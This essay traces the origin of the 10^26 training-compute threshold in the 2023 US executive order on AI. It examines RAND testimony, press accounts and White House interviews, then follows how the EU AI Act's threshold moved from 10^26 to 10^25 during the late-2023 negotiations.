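The footnotes don't give a source for the figure either. Matheny's cite works on American leadership in AI, Chinese strategy and military uses of the technology. Alstott cites only Matheny's June testimony, and he wrote that his own statement "builds" on it. The two appearances of 10^26 in RAND testimony therefore count as one piece of evidence. All four statements also carry RAND's standard notice that testimony "is not a research publication". They are evidence that RAND gave advice containing the number, but not that it had done research to arrive at it.

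### Alstott's six recommendations and the order

Senator Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the resemblance between the testimony and the order against RAND. On 13 September 2024 he wrote to Matheny that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that Alstott had given Congress. The letter is openly hostile, and in much of it Cruz accuses the Biden administration of planning to censor speech through AI rules. But anyone can check his claim about the recommendations, because both documents are public. Cruz's footnote only tells the reader to compare them, while the table matches the six items to particular sections.

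| Recommendation by Alstott, September 2023 | Provision in the order, October 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips: report them, secure them, and check the identity of customers running very large computations | Owners report clusters of 10^20 operations per second; cloud companies would report foreign customers' large training runs | Reporting adopted, at a higher line; customer checks weakened; security duty absent |
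| 2. Models above 10^26 operations: developers must maintain responsible security during and after training | Developers above 10^26 must tell the government what protections they have | Weakened to disclosure; same number |
| 3. Independent assessment of those models before training, during it and before release, with the option of holding back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of red-team tests | Weakened; independence and the power to hold back a model absent |
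| 4. A safe harbour in which companies and government share safety and security problems | Nothing equivalent in sections 4.1 to 4.4, on safety and security | Absent |
| 5. Providers of gene-synthesis services and machines must check who their customers are | A framework encourages providers to screen customers; federal research funders must make its use a condition of grants | Weakened |
| 6. Providers must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening of sequences, with technical standards and stress tests | Weakened; length threshold absent |

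Cruz's claim is true only if "captures" means "deals with the same subject", and even then it is true for five of the six recommendations. The order did not impose any of them as Alstott wrote them.

Alstott asked the government to require good security practices, but Section 4.2 of the Biden administration's order only required companies to describe their security measures. A company with weak protection against theft could comply by describing that protection accurately. Disclosure might still have pushed companies to improve, since few would want to tell the Commerce Department that a valuable model was poorly protected, but that pressure is much weaker than a legal minimum.

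The testimony and the order differ most on independent assessment. Alstott compared his proposal with the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and he told Hassan that the government could give a model "a green light or a red light". The order called for some of what such a review would need, including the planned guidelines for red-team tests and Department of Energy tools for evaluating whether AI could help create nuclear, biological and other threats. It also directed the Department of Homeland Security to recommend to the president how to regulate models that carried such risks, including through required safety evaluations. But section 4.2 did not require a company to submit its model to an outside assessor or to wait for the result.

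A president may not have had the power to go further. Alstott said at the hearing that no part of government had clear authority over an AI system likely to cause millions of deaths. He said that authority "needs to be created" and spoke of Congress placing it, perhaps in a new agency or in the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. By his account, an order based on existing statutes could require information but could not block the release of a model. Matheny had described a way around this at the June hearing. The government could require safety testing in its contracts with cloud companies, which would then have to require it of all the AI developers who rented their machines. Sections 4.1 to 4.4 of the order do not include that idea.

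The executive order has no safe harbour, which usually means a promise that people who disclose a problem will not face legal consequences for disclosing it. Alstott wanted companies and officials to tell each other about faults in their systems as they found them and to work on solutions together. Under section 4.2, information goes only from companies to the government, and the section adds no legal protection for a company that reports something embarrassing. The closest thing in the order is an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board of outside experts, which was to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security on matters such as incident response, but a company could not admit a fault to the board and expect immunity.

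The order followed RAND's two recommendations on gene synthesis more closely. It directed the White House science office to set criteria for risky sequences and to standardise methods for screening orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-sciences research had to make buying from compliant suppliers a condition of their grants, but a private buyer with no federal grant could still go elsewhere. This part of the order is poor evidence of RAND's influence, because Murdick endorsed DNA screening at the same hearing and the order directed officials to draw on "existing United States Government guidance", which shows that the idea was already circulating inside the government.

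### A closer match in April

Cruz chose the September testimony, but the April statement resembles section 4.2 more closely. In April, Matheny proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel reports on training runs, trained models and computing clusters, and six months later the order used the act to compel reports on all three. The order also used 10^26 to decide who must report, as Matheny did in June, whereas Alstott used it in September to decide who must meet security standards.

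The testimony and the executive order share a statute and a list of three things to report. These similarities are more distinctive than a shared power of ten, but officials could have arrived at both independently. To get information from companies without waiting for Congress, they needed an existing law that let them demand it, and the Defense Production Act was a natural candidate. Once they had decided to oversee AI through compute, the obvious things to ask about were clusters, training runs and weights.

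Matheny's threshold for models was 100 billion parameters, while the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model starts at "tens of billions". Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, would fall below Matheny's threshold but meet the order's. The order also uses parameter count differently, as part of the definition, and the count does not trigger reporting by itself.

### Where the cluster line could have come from

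The order's threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second, does not appear in any of the RAND statements. Matheny and Alstott both measured clusters by number of chips. Comparing the thresholds requires choosing a chip, and the H100 is a fair choice for 2023. It performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

Ten thousand H100s, Alstott's threshold, therefore have a combined speed of 10^19 operations per second in the 16-bit format, a tenth of the order's threshold, and 2 × 10^19 in the 8-bit format, a fifth of it. The order does not name a format, although its phrase "theoretical maximum computing capacity" could refer to the higher figure. The owner of a cluster would have had to report it at 100,000 H100s under the 16-bit reading and at 50,000 under the 8-bit reading.

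The next table uses the 16-bit speed and shows how long a cluster at each line would need to reach 10^26 operations. The last column assumes that the chips achieve 30% of their peak, Epoch AI's default.

| Line | Speed with H100s (operations per second) | Time to 10^26 at peak | Time to 10^26 at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April and June: 1,000 chips | 10^18 | 3.2 years | 10.6 years |
| Alstott, September: 10,000 chips | 10^19 | 116 days | about 13 months |
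| Executive order: 10^20 operations per second | 10^20 | 11.6 days | 39 days |

Alstott's two thresholds fit together. Ten thousand chips is close to the smallest cluster of H100s that could complete a 10^26 training run in about a year, so a rule with his numbers would have alerted the government to nearly every place where such a run could happen. He didn't say he had worked this out, and he might have chosen 10,000 simply because it is a round number. But his thresholds fit together much better than Matheny's, which may be why RAND's example rose from 1,000 chips to 10,000 over the summer.

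The order's cluster threshold is too high to serve the same purpose. A company with 20,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about two months at peak speed, or a little over six months at 30% of peak, without having to report the cluster, though it would still have to report the model. The gap is more serious for foreign customers of American cloud companies, because the interim test in section 4.2(c) covers only runs that cross both thresholds. A foreign customer training above 10^26 on the same 20,000 chips would fall outside it.

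A drafter could plausibly have reached 10^20 operations per second in at least two ways. One was to start from 10^26 and choose the cluster that would finish such a run in exactly a million seconds. Another was to assume 100,000 of the best available chips at 10^15 operations per second each. The text doesn't favour either explanation. A simple conversion of Alstott's 10,000 chips is less likely, since the result is nearer to 10^19 in either number format.

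The order's cluster threshold also covers engineering details that RAND's public statements leave out. Its conditions on location and networking exclude chips that could not easily train one model together. It sets a computing speed, whereas RAND's witnesses gave a number of chips. Unlike a limit of 10,000 chips, a speed limit does not allow more computing power each year as chips improve, and it does not require officials to keep deciding which chips count as "advanced".

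### What a matching number can establish

The figure of 10^26 operations appeared in a public congressional document 130 days before Biden signed the order, and in a second one 41 days before. Any official working on the order that summer could have read it, and RAND cannot have taken it from the published text. The testimony contains no such precedent for the order's computing-cluster threshold, so if officials did borrow from RAND's public statements, they borrowed selectively.

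The dates do not show who influenced whom. Officials may have read the testimony or heard the number from RAND in private. They may also have been discussing 10^26 already and mentioned it to Matheny or Alstott, who had both worked in the White House offices concerned. Press reports that RAND staff supplied draft text for the order are more direct evidence on this question than the wording. RAND and the White House might also have both picked up the figure from other researchers' work, such as "Frontier AI Regulation".

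The order's most unusual details do not appear in RAND's public testimony. The most surprising omission is the threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, because biological weapons were the main danger Alstott described to the Senate and two of his six recommendations dealt with them. Whoever proposed the lower threshold must have known how little compute biological models use. That person could have been a government scientist, an outside researcher, or someone at RAND who did not put the idea into testimony.

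## Accounts of who drafted the executive order and whom the White House consulted

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for the executive order, particularly for section 4, which contains both the reporting duty and the 10^26 threshold. RAND said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI when Biden signed the order, has explained in three long interviews why he thought computing power mattered and why the administration wanted companies to hand over their safety tests, but he did not explain the 10^26 figure. The accounts from people involved are therefore fairly good evidence about the reporting duty but poor evidence about why the threshold was set at 10^26.

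### RAND's part in section 4

Politico published Brendan Bordelon's story "Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order" about six weeks after Biden signed the order. Senator Cruz relied on it in his September 2024 letter to Matheny, which says Bordelon reported that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's post) and other RAND staff supplied "substantial" drafts and were particularly involved in writing section 4. VentureBeat, a technology news site, summarised the story as showing that RAND researchers were key influences on the order's requirements. Both were repeating Politico's reporting, so neither separately confirms it.

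The people who have described RAND's role differ in how close they were to the drafting and in what they stood to gain.

| Account | Closeness to the drafting | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny, days before the signing: RAND had helped the White House draft the order | High, since he ran RAND and spoke before the text was public; known through Politico and Cruz | The head of a research organisation has reason to make its influence sound large |
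| RAND spokesperson, by December 2023: initial recommendations for some provisions | Medium, since the spokesperson answered for colleagues who did the work | RAND presents itself as nonpartisan and had reason to play its part down |
| Politico, December 2023: substantial drafts, mainly for section 4 | Medium, since reporters depend on what participants tell them | A large role makes a better story, but an error would damage the outlet |
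| Cruz, September 2024: an "outsized role" | Low, since he relied on Politico and on comparing public documents | High, since he opposed the order and wrote during an election campaign |
| RAND spokesperson, after Biden left office: Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order | Medium | Trump had revoked the order, and a link to it no longer helped RAND |

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An organisation can make its "initial recommendations" by sending draft text, which officials then rewrite. Matheny could have said that RAND helped even if Alstott and others had a role and he did not. The accounts disagree about how much of the signed order came from RAND, and only the drafts could settle that.

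Even if Politico was right, RAND's involvement in section 4 doesn't show that RAND chose 10^26. RAND could have worked mainly on the DNA-screening provisions, which followed its testimony fairly closely. But if RAND drafted section 4.2, it probably included the figure, since its witnesses had already given that number to Congress twice. Nobody in these accounts says that RAND wrote section 4.2 or that its draft contained a number.

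Cruz gave RAND until 27 September 2024 to explain its role in detail and to identify every employee, contractor and consultant who had advised anyone in the federal government on the order before publication. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship Agenda* (2024) lists five requests, including one for a list of meetings. A full answer would show who had the opportunity to suggest the compute threshold. But Cruz cared mainly about speech and censorship, and RAND could have described its role in detail without mentioning the threshold.

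### Alstott's unpublished licensing plan

An April 2023 document is a more promising lead on the number than anything in the letter. About two weeks before Biden signed the order, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of think tanks and congressional fellowships. It reported that on 19 April Alstott had emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder set up. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He added that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet.

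RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed what the email said and said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it was not final. Matheny gave his example of 10^27 "bit operations" to a Senate subcommittee on the same day, so two people at RAND were presenting proposals on large AI models at once.

Politico did not report whether Alstott's April plan had a compute threshold. But any licensing scheme needs a rule for deciding which models require a licence, and his September testimony used 10^26 operations for a similar purpose, so the plan could well contain an early version of the figure. If it does, RAND had the number before "Frontier AI Regulation" came out in July, but it would still be unclear whether Alstott worked it out or heard it from someone else.

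The recipients Politico identified were congressional staff and a philanthropic network, so the email is evidence of what RAND was proposing in general, not of what the White House received. Even if RAND's plan reached the drafters, Biden's order did not include its main idea, a licensing regime.

### The White House team

Buchanan was emphasizing computing power before he joined the government, which makes RAND less necessary to explain the choice of compute. He taught at Georgetown University and worked at its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose founding director was Matheny. His summer 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong", argued that policymakers should worry less about data and more about computing power. In late 2025, he said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the scaling-law paper and GPT-3, both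 from 2020, had convinced him and others about to join the Biden administration of the importance of computing power.

He described a small group that arrived at the White House in 2021 with the same view, including Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins. They spent 2021 and 2022 working on restrictions to stop China from buying the most advanced AI chips. The administration issued those rules in October 2022, a year before the executive order and six months before Matheny first gave Congress a figure for training compute. The White House was already using computing power to influence AI development, so it did not need to get the idea from congressional testimony.

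Matheny was part of the same White House effort. He worked there from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Buchanan, who recalled Matheny asking whether the government could find ten other technologies where a similar policy would work. Matheny then moved to RAND and was its president when its staff advised on the order. If the 10^26 figure passed between RAND and the White House, the people involved had worked together and already agreed about compute. That makes it harder to say who had the idea first, and "outside adviser" is a slightly misleading description of Matheny or Alstott.

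Buchanan became special adviser on AI in June 2023, the same month Matheny gave the House science committee the 10^26 figure. He told ChinaTalk that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, had backed his team throughout. He thought his own advantage was that he could explain AI to people like Reed, Sullivan and the president, who had many other issues to manage. It seems unlikely that any of those three picked the exponent. A technical adviser or an agency official probably proposed it, and the senior staff accepted it as part of a larger package.

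Buchanan called Elizabeth Kelly a "key partner" in the executive order on a Washington AI Network (2024) podcast that June. She later led the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tested advanced models. Buchanan also said that the administration talked to European officials throughout the drafting of the AI Act and that Kelly was a main contact in many of those conversations. US and European officials therefore had plenty of chances to discuss thresholds, but he didn't say that they did.

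Buchanan sometimes made the drafting group sound smaller than it was. In *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, the interviewer told him that an earlier speaker thought the administration's AI documents read as if different governments had written them. Buchanan replied that the policy "was written by the same people". Moments later he credited Alondra Nelson and her team at the White House science office with leading the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document from 2022. Pirate Wires, a news site critical of Biden's approach, looked at what 35 former staff members whose work had involved AI policy did after leaving office. It doubted that everyone writing the policy had agreed on its priorities. Most of the senior staff had gone to universities and think tanks, so a good many people might know where the order's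 compute threshold came from.

### What Buchanan has said about numbers

None of the three interviewers asked Buchanan why the order used 10^26. The closest question came from Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, who asked what "tripwires" should bring the government in. Buchanan named dangers such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. He defended the order's use of the Defense Production Act to get companies' safety test results, and said one chief executive had estimated that complying took about one employee-day a year. He didn't mention training compute in that answer.

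He did discuss technical parameters for the chip restrictions. He said that, in hindsight, the first version in 2022 should have used the measure officials adopted in 2023, which was based on a chip's performance per unit of area. He would have liked another try at setting such parameters. That experience would have given the team a good reason to make 10^26 provisional, though this is only an inference, since he was talking about chips.

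He said that the government had expertise in biology that AI companies lacked, and that the companies had been the first to point this out. He was explaining why the administration created the AI Safety Institute, but his comments make it a little more likely that the order's lower threshold for biological models came from a government scientist.

At the CSIS event, the interviewer, Gregory Allen, said that officials writing a rule must give the justifications the law requires but need not list every reason they had. He was asking whether fear of advanced AI lay behind the 2022 chip restrictions, which officials had justified by China's military uses. Buchanan declined to speak for his colleagues and said only that he personally had long believed in the importance of compute. Allen's point also limits what readers can learn from the text of section 4.2, which gives no reason for its threshold.

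Buchanan is the best-placed witness in these accounts, since he was in the White House when officials wrote the order. He was also defending his own record, and by late 2025 he was doing some advisory work for Anthropic and other AI companies, as he said on ChinaTalk. Those interests might lead him to exaggerate how well the reporting rule worked or how small a burden it was, but they give him less obvious reason to hide where a round number came from. He probably hasn't explained the number's origin because interviewers were more interested in other things.

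### From voluntary promises to a legal duty

Buchanan told the Washington AI Network how the reporting duty came about. Biden and Vice President Harris brought the heads of AI companies to the White House in May 2023 to discuss voluntary commitments. The companies returned in July and promised independent red-team tests before releasing a system, checks for security threats and bias, and published reports on each system. The order then used the Defense Production Act to hold the companies to their promises and to get more detailed test results than they were publishing. Fifteen companies had signed up to the voluntary commitments by June 2024.

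The reporting duty could have come from the July commitments rather than from RAND. If companies had already promised to test their models, asking them for the results was an obvious next step. But RAND could still be a source, because Matheny had proposed using the same statute on 19 April, before the companies came to the White House. Officials might have taken the subject of the reports from the July commitments and the legal method from RAND, or thought of both themselves.

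The voluntary commitments had no compute threshold. Where they referred to particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than any the industry had released. This capability standard rose as companies released more powerful models. It was adequate for voluntary commitments, but a legal duty needed a criterion that companies could check before training.

The scope of the July commitments may also help to explain why the order's threshold was so high, since the commitments, like the order, left out existing models. But if officials wanted a number that meant "more powerful than today's models", 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26 would have worked as well as 10^26. Buchanan does not describe the number as derived from the commitments in any of his three interviews.

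The companies' proposals that spring were also vague about where to set the threshold, and none gave a figure like 10^26. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May that compute would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a licence, but that he would prefer a threshold based on what models could do. OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence*, published the following week, proposed international inspection of projects above some level of capability or of resources such as compute. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, also from May, called for licences for foundation models, with high capability as the main test.

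AI companies disagreed about regulation. In June 2023 Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote on Twitter that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The executive order came closer to Clark's position than to Sam Altman's support for licensing.

### Donors, hiring documents and the charge of influence

Much of the press coverage was about money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Cruz was therefore wrong to describe it as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does have links to both companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017.

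The foundation also funded the organisations closest to the order. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. According to Politico's October article, it gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on the risks of advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Cruz said RAND received $16 million for AI work and cited two grants for "emerging technology", so he may have been counting different grants. In September 2023 Matheny became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. RAND's spokesperson said RAND had reviewed the post for conflicts of interest and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

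Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could help entrench big companies by promoting licences that only a few firms could get. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, countered that rules aimed at frontier models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not start-ups, because start-ups were building less dangerous systems.

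Neither argument is very strong when applied to section 4.2. The order required no licence, and by the estimate Buchanan quoted, the paperwork would have taken about a day a year. For anyone who can afford a 10^26 training run, that burden is too small to keep a rival out of the market or hold OpenAI back. Raji's objection would be more serious if the reporting threshold had been a step towards licensing, as some of its supporters hoped.

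Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, had a different complaint. He thought the network was persuading Washington to focus on speculative catastrophes at the expense of harms AI was already causing, and that lawmakers might not realise who was paying for the advice. This criticism fits section 4.2 better, because companies had to report test results on weapons, hacking and self-replication, while a small model that discriminated against job applicants would have fallen far below the threshold. Other parts of the order did deal with hiring, housing and health care, as Buchanan pointed out at CSIS, so the criticism applies more to the compute threshold than to the order as a whole.

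Journalists disagreed about how hidden the influence was. In a Fortune newsletter on Politico's October findings, Sage Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" exerting influence across Washington. Some of the evidence supports her, including Alstott's request to keep his plan offline. But the foundation published the RAND grants on its website. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which used the foundation's money to place fellows in congressional offices and agencies, also listed its fellows publicly. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. According to an older Open Philanthropy document that Politico found, the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but they did not need to hold any particular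 worldview.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on records that the newspaper obtained under freedom-of-information law. The records show that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university every month.

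Because of the reimbursement, taxpayers bore the cost of Buchanan's salary, whereas Open Philanthropy's money paid for the Horizon fellows. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the law to hire AI experts.

The Examiner's main example of a policy that benefited Anthropic was the restriction on chip exports, which the company later urged the Trump administration to keep. The article doesn't discuss the 10^26 threshold. In 2020, before Anthropic existed, Buchanan argued for a focus on compute, so he cannot have gotten the idea from the company, although he credits a paper by people who later founded it.

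The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that ties to CSET do not prove that its funders dictated anyone's views. Grantees could also disagree considerably. At CSET, Lohn and Musser had doubted that compute could keep growing as it had, and Murdick was much less worried than Alstott about chatbots and biological weapons. Open Philanthropy's money could still have affected which experts had the time and the jobs to advise the government, which would help explain why people who thought about catastrophic risk and compute were close to the White House in 2023. It would not explain why they settled on 10^26, and neither Cruz nor the critics whom Politico quoted in October accused the foundation of wanting a particular threshold.

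## How 10^25 entered the EU AI Act: the negotiating record

On 28 November 2023 Spain, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, sent the other member states a draft of the AI Act with a threshold of 10^26 operations, the figure from an order President Biden had signed four weeks earlier. By 6 December a new version had lowered the threshold to 10^25. Neither text gave a reason for its figure, and neither did the negotiators in their reported remarks from those weeks. The best clues are the other provisions that the drafters changed along with the number.

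### Early drafts without a compute threshold

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their use. A program that ranks job applicants would face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. Training compute was not a criterion, since the same model could be part of both products.

The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, adopted its position in late 2022. It added rules for general-purpose AI *systems* and left the Commission to work out the details. Parliament's position of June 2023 instead covered foundation models, the large models underneath such systems, and set out their duties in the law itself. In the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), the 28 November note that contains the 10^26 draft, the Spanish presidency described both approaches as aiming to share responsibility more fairly between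 companies that build models and companies that build products on them.

Neither position had a compute threshold. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) reported that Parliament's committees had agreed their text in May. The text defined foundation models by their broad training data and adaptability to many tasks. Parliament did not need a threshold because the same duties applied to every model that met this definition. The idea of treating some foundation models more strictly than others came in the autumn.

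### Tiers in search of a criterion

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of an EU law in closed negotiations called trilogues. Euractiv, a Brussels news site, reported that the Spanish presidency sent governments a paper on possible compromises before the AI Act trilogue of 24 October, including ways to deal with foundation models. Gulf News, citing people familiar with the talks, reported an emerging plan to put extra constraints on the biggest systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, without overburdening start-ups, though negotiators had not yet put the plan in writing.

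Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Euronews (2023) four days before the trilogue that any definition would include models such as ChatGPT, because it was "at the top of the food chain" in power. He said the negotiators still needed "technical criteria" to identify the right models and were working hard on them. He said this ten days before Biden signed the American order.

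The trilogue negotiators agreed on the outline of a deal but not on its criteria. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, Parliament gave up its plan for equal rules on all foundation models and accepted stricter duties for the most powerful ones, whose developers were mostly outside Europe. The law firm Morgan Lewis told clients in *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) that negotiators still had to define a "high impact" model.

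Compute was already one of the candidates for sorting models into tiers. *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), which Google wrote for the negotiators that month, argues against using FLOP, training data or user numbers for this purpose. It refers to separate proposed tiers for "very capable foundation models" and "general purpose AI systems at scale". It criticises compute thresholds in general and does not discuss a particular figure, which suggests that there may not yet have been one.

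### What companies and campaigners advised

Google accepted that larger training runs tended to produce more capable models, but only if the architecture, training algorithm and data stayed the same, and in practice all three kept changing. The company pointed to small models such as Mistral 7B that performed surprisingly well, and to models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. A compute threshold would miss such models even if they were dangerous. The Commission later decided not to count a parent model's compute, which leaves this serious objection partly unanswered.

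Another of Google's arguments is weaker. Google imagined two models trained with the same compute, only one of which had gone through careful data checks and safety testing. That model would be much safer, but a compute threshold would treat the two alike. However, the negotiators wanted the threshold to decide which developers had to do the testing, and a developer that has already tested its model loses little under a rule that requires tests.

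Google preferred to classify models by benchmark tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. But it conceded that such tests were "not commonly established or defined" and said that experts, companies and regulators would have to develop them, preferably through voluntary codes. Negotiators wanted a law by the end of the year and could not use tests that had not yet been developed.

Industry positions differed. Microsoft (2023) advised the negotiators in September that Parliament's rules for foundation models were better targeted than the Council's rules for general-purpose systems, which might burden many low-risk products. Table.Media's *Industry calls for new approach to foundation models* (2023) reported that in November the German and French industry associations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach. They objected to having tiers at all, so their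 letter offers no guidance on where to draw the line between them.

On the other side, Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act Foundation Models From Gridlock to Go Ahead* defended tiers on the grounds that small companies may be unable to fix flaws that begin in the models they build on. RCG's *AI Act Trilogue*, a civil-society position paper, asked for a new AI Office that would set thresholds for frontier models. For guidance on how to define them, it referred readers to Appendix A of "Frontier AI Regulation", where Anderljung and colleagues had given 10^26 as an example.

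RCG's footnote shows that people lobbying on the AI Act knew the academic source and were passing it to negotiators. This would help explain how 10^26 got into the November draft, but not why 10^25 replaced it, since Appendix A mentions models one order of magnitude below 10^26 only in connection with light rules on open release.

### Three governments against binding rules

The October outline deal broke down within weeks. The Spanish presidency presented a draft with duties for foundation models on 5 November, and the details were again controversial, according to Tech Policy Press. Tudorache and his co-rapporteur Brando Benifei then drafted a response to the Council's ideas about "high-impact" models. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, citing Euractiv, reported that the response contained four criteria with firm thresholds. The negotiators expected to discuss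 it on 9 November.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, did not give the values, so the rapporteurs' paper is probably the most useful missing document in the European record. If compute was one of the four criteria, the paper would show what threshold Parliament's lead negotiators wanted before any publicly known number appeared in the Council's draft. A figure of 10^25 would make Parliament the likely source of the final threshold, while 10^24 would suggest that the two sides compromised on a number between their positions.

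By 10 November, growing opposition had put the whole law at risk, according to a Euractiv report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct*. The three largest EU countries then proposed in an unofficial paper that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". Such a system would not need a legal line between ordinary models and the most powerful ones, because the law would impose few binding duties on either.

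Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models summarised the positions on 1 December. Parliament insisted on requirements, the Commission proposed two tiers, and the Council was divided between Spain, which also wanted two tiers, and the three governments that did not. Stanford CRFM (2023) added that Mistral, a French foundation model developer, had "loudly raised concerns" about the cost of compliance.

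Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" issue and said there were "strong forces at play", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Benifei suggested leaving some details out of the text for the proposed AI Office to develop later. That suggestion mattered because it offered a way to agree on a law without agreeing on how to measure a model.

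### The draft with 10^26

The Commission tried to restart the talks on 19 November with a compromise text, covered in the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). Nine days later the Spanish presidency sent governments the note with the 10^26 draft attached and asked whether they could accept it.

The draft introduced most of the mechanisms now in the AI Act, including the definition of high-impact capabilities and the presumption based on training compute. It set the presumption at 10^26 floating-point operations, mistyped as "10~26". In its covering note, the presidency referred to "two quantitative thresholds". Under the second, the law would presume that a model had a significant impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

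The member states' ambassadors approved the presidency's revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*. Without their agreement, the presidency would have entered the final trilogue with no mandate on the hardest issue. Unless the ambassadors changed the annex in that meeting, the Council's position at the start of the trilogue was 10^26.

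The draft does not mention the US order, but it uses the same number and already has the definition of a floating-point operation that the final Act shares with the order. Either the number or the definition could have come from another source, but without any copying, both are unlikely to have appeared in a European draft 29 days after Biden signed the order.

The Europeans could also have learned the number in the transatlantic conversations that Buchanan described, perhaps before the order came out, but it would still have come from the Americans.

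### The draft with 10^25

The next available text is the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). Its file name includes the date 6 December, when the final trilogue opened, and the label "v4". According to a line at the top, bold type marks changes from the Commission's version 2, so a version 3 probably existed. The Commission, which had no vote on the final law, was therefore drafting the text when the number changed, or shortly before.

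The drafters changed much more than the exponent.

| Provision | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for the presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP, counted cumulatively |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | Creates a presumption of market impact, a separate route to systemic-risk status | One of several criteria in an annex, which the Commission weighs |
| How the Commission can change the threshold | Implementing act | Delegated act |
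| Duty to evaluate the model | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Other duties for models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model, help to draw up codes | Assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model, carry out adversarial testing, report energy use |
| Openly released models | Governments asked whether they could accept an exemption | Exempt from most duties unless they carry systemic risk |

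The word "cumulative" makes the threshold stricter than the exponent alone would suggest. The November text counted compute "used for its training". A cumulative count leaves developers less room to exclude later stages of training, so it could give the same model a higher total.

The December draft also shows signs of haste. The drafters deleted market reach as a basis for systemic-risk status but left in a reference to it. They changed implementing acts to delegated acts but kept the reference to Article 74(2), which in the November text was the procedure for implementing acts. They pasted the business-user test into the annex with its old number, so a "4" appears between items "e" and "f". Given this haste, they may never have written a paper to justify 10^25.

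A proposed recital in the same draft suggested that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, could count as general-purpose. This test for the lower tier was based on the number of parameters, not compute.

Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on rules for general-purpose models during the first part of the final trilogue. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) summarised Euractiv's report on 7 December, including the rule that automatically classed models above 10^25 as "systemic". Euractiv reported that the negotiators took a break after 22 hours, still far apart on police use of AI. They finished on 8 December, after more than 30 hours of talks, according to Henning, a reporter for the German site netzpolitik.org.

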